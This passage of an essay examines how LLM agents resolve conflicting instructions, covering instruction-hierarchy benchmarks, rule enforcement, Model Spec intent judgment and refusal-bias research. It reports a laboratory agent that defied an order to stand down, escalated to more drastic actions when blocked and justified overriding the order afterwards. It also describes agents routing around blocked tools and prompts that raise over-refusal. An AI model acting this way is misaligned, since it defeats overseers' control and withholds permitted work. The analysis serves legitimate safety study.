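The sentence helped the two stronger models, but they still broke the stated order in up to 17% of runs for some types of conflict. Pandey's abstract gives 3–10%, which is lower than some of the detailed results. Even with the sentence, the smallest model followed the user's memory in most of the conflicts about facts and procedure.

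Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lowest number wins. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the share that followed the right one ranged from 51% for the weakest model to 99% for Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on. Qwen's score falls to 87% if replies that followed neither instruction count as failures. No model reliably kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

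*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a harder test, ManyIH-Bench, which has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. In a coding task, for instance, one instruction asks for indentation with two spaces and another for tabs, while other groups of instructions disagree about names or quotation marks. The model must follow the highest-ranked instruction in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%.

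These scores understate how often the models make each decision correctly, because one mistake fails the whole task. The coding tasks have six winning instructions on average. A model that followed each instruction 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 43% of tasks with six winning instructions (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% without reasoning and 60.9% with a high level of reasoning.

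More worryingly, the way the order is written affects the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues changed the format of the ranks from "lowest number wins" to "highest number wins", GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points. Shifting the numbers slightly without changing their order also changed whether GPT-5.4 passed or failed 16% of the coding tasks. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but a combining algorithm would have given identical results.

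Supporters of stated precedence can reply that training will fix this. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on tasks in which a lower-ranked message tries to make the model break a higher-ranked one. The model improved on tests of conflicting instructions, including types it hadn't trained on, without refusing too many ordinary requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since Zhang and colleagues' tests. But an agent that handled 98% of conflicts correctly and faced 50 a day would still make about one wrong choice a day.

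Better obedience also doesn't help if the stated order is wrong. Pandey's sentence didn't mention safety, but when GPT-OSS-20B followed it, the model went from usually respecting the user's prohibitions to usually breaking them. A developer could avoid this with a finer order, for example by letting a user's prohibition override any procedure. The agent would then not email the client at 6 pm, whatever the manager's reason for the instruction. But if the agent doesn't count a ticket reply as an email, the order doesn't apply.

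### Translating instructions into enforced rules

Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce prohibitions, because a message can always lose out to other text. In the laboratory, the barrier that held was the operating system's refusal to give the agent administrator rights. Amazon's Cedar can provide such a barrier, since AWS uses it to control which tools agents may call. Somebody first has to turn the manager's sentence into a rule, though, and the obvious version is:

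*Forbid sending an email if the recipient is a client and the hour is 17 or later.*

This rule allows an email at 2 am because 2 is less than 17. To fix it, the author has to choose an end time for the ban, a time zone and probably a weekend policy. The rule also needs a reliable list of client addresses.

"Answer urgent tickets at once" has no equivalent in Cedar, which can allow or block an action but can't make an agent perform one. The nearest translation is a permit for replies to urgent tickets, and the ban on evening email would override it. If the company wants the client to get a reply in the evening, the policy's author has to write an exception for urgent tickets into the ban. A separate system, such as AgenticRei's record of duties and deadlines, would have to check that the agent replied.

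The main objection to translating instructions into rules is that whoever writes the rule, which may be another language model, still has to interpret the ambiguous instruction. ManyIH-Bench gives a rough idea of how accurate a model can be. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write many of the benchmark's conflicting instructions, each with a test of whether a reply obeys it, and their human check found the evaluation faithful in more than 80% of cases. Translating a manager's sentence is probably harder, because the model would have to work out what someone else meant, whereas in the benchmark it wrote both the instruction and the test.

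A defender of translation can reply that its errors occur before the agent acts. A translator interprets the sentence once, and the rule then gives the same answer every time. MetaPermit asks a model to interpret each tool call as it happens, so its decision can vary between identical runs. A company can also review a translation without reading the code. Software like the tools for comparing policies could list emails that the rule allows or blocks, and the manager would quickly notice the one at 2 am. The list should also include a reply to a client whose server is down, since that might prompt the manager to add an exception.

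This works best when the manager can recognise a wrong result and the conditions are facts that software can look up. An instruction such as "don't bother clients with trivial matters" doesn't depend on facts of that kind. Enforcement must also cover every route to the same result. The laboratory's agent responded to each obstacle by trying something more drastic, so an agent that can't use the email tool might send its message through the ticket system.

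An "ask" rule would soften the rigidity, because the harness could hold each evening email until somebody on call approved it.

### Judging what the person meant

Another approach is to have the model work out what the person would want. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

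The revision keeps precedence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command, which explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. A new part describes how conversations and saved memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A memory can therefore serve as evidence of a preference. For example, remembering that the manager complained about evening newsletters gives the agent a reason to email the client at 6 pm, while remembering a contract that forbids evening contact gives it a reason not to.

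The danger is that a model that can find a good exception can also find a bad one. When Cuadros and Maiga questioned the laboratory's agent afterwards, it said the tool's benefits were so great that they "surely" invalidated the order to stand down. This explanation may not reflect what caused the behaviour, but it has the form of a judgment about intent, namely that the head of the laboratory would no longer want the prohibition.

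OpenAI limits what the model may judge. In March 2026, it argued against training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It wanted them to follow the chain of command even where some people would disagree with the result. Under the October version, the model judges intent within firm safety boundaries and under human oversight. The laboratory's agent had conflicting guidelines and almost no enforced limits, so its failure is weaker evidence against this arrangement than against relying on judgment alone.

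Whether models can exercise the judgment well enough is a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 6 pm ticket is difficult because there are good reasons on both sides. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had presented tests of how well models follow the Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, which should help OpenAI find failures of judgment. But OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

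Clearer instructions may not improve a model's judgment much. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models in November, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on harmful and harmless requests. They used signal detection theory to separate two reasons a model might refuse harmful requests more often. It may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or readier to refuse anything.

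The wording of the system prompt mostly changed how readily models refused. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure this with a criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 under prompts that encouraged refusing. For a model with roughly average ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (2.4 on their scale), that change raises refusals from about 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from about 4% to 7% of harmless ones. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more, but did not reliably make them more accurate. Differences in accuracy came mainly from the choice of model.

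These figures come from the study's harmful and harmless requests, not its conflicting instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received only 28 to 30 of those requests. If the pattern carries over, rewriting "never email clients after 5 pm" in stronger terms would make an agent hold back more emails, including some the manager would have wanted sent.

Pandey suggests that an agent in doubt should follow the more restrictive instruction, because people can usually recover from a delay but often can't undo an action. That seems right for deleting accounts or migrating a database. But when the client's server is down, a delay may do more damage than an unwanted email, so the agent still has to judge which mistake would be worse.

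Asking the manager or someone on call would avoid the guess. If nobody is available, the agent could act and then report which instruction it set aside, so the manager can add an exception. In Pandey's tests, GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that often stopped to ask about a conflict. Counting only runs in which it wrote any text, it asked in 31 of 79 without the precedence sentence and 11 of 53 with it. A developer who adds such a sentence should therefore also tell the agent to report the conflicts it settles, and check that it does.
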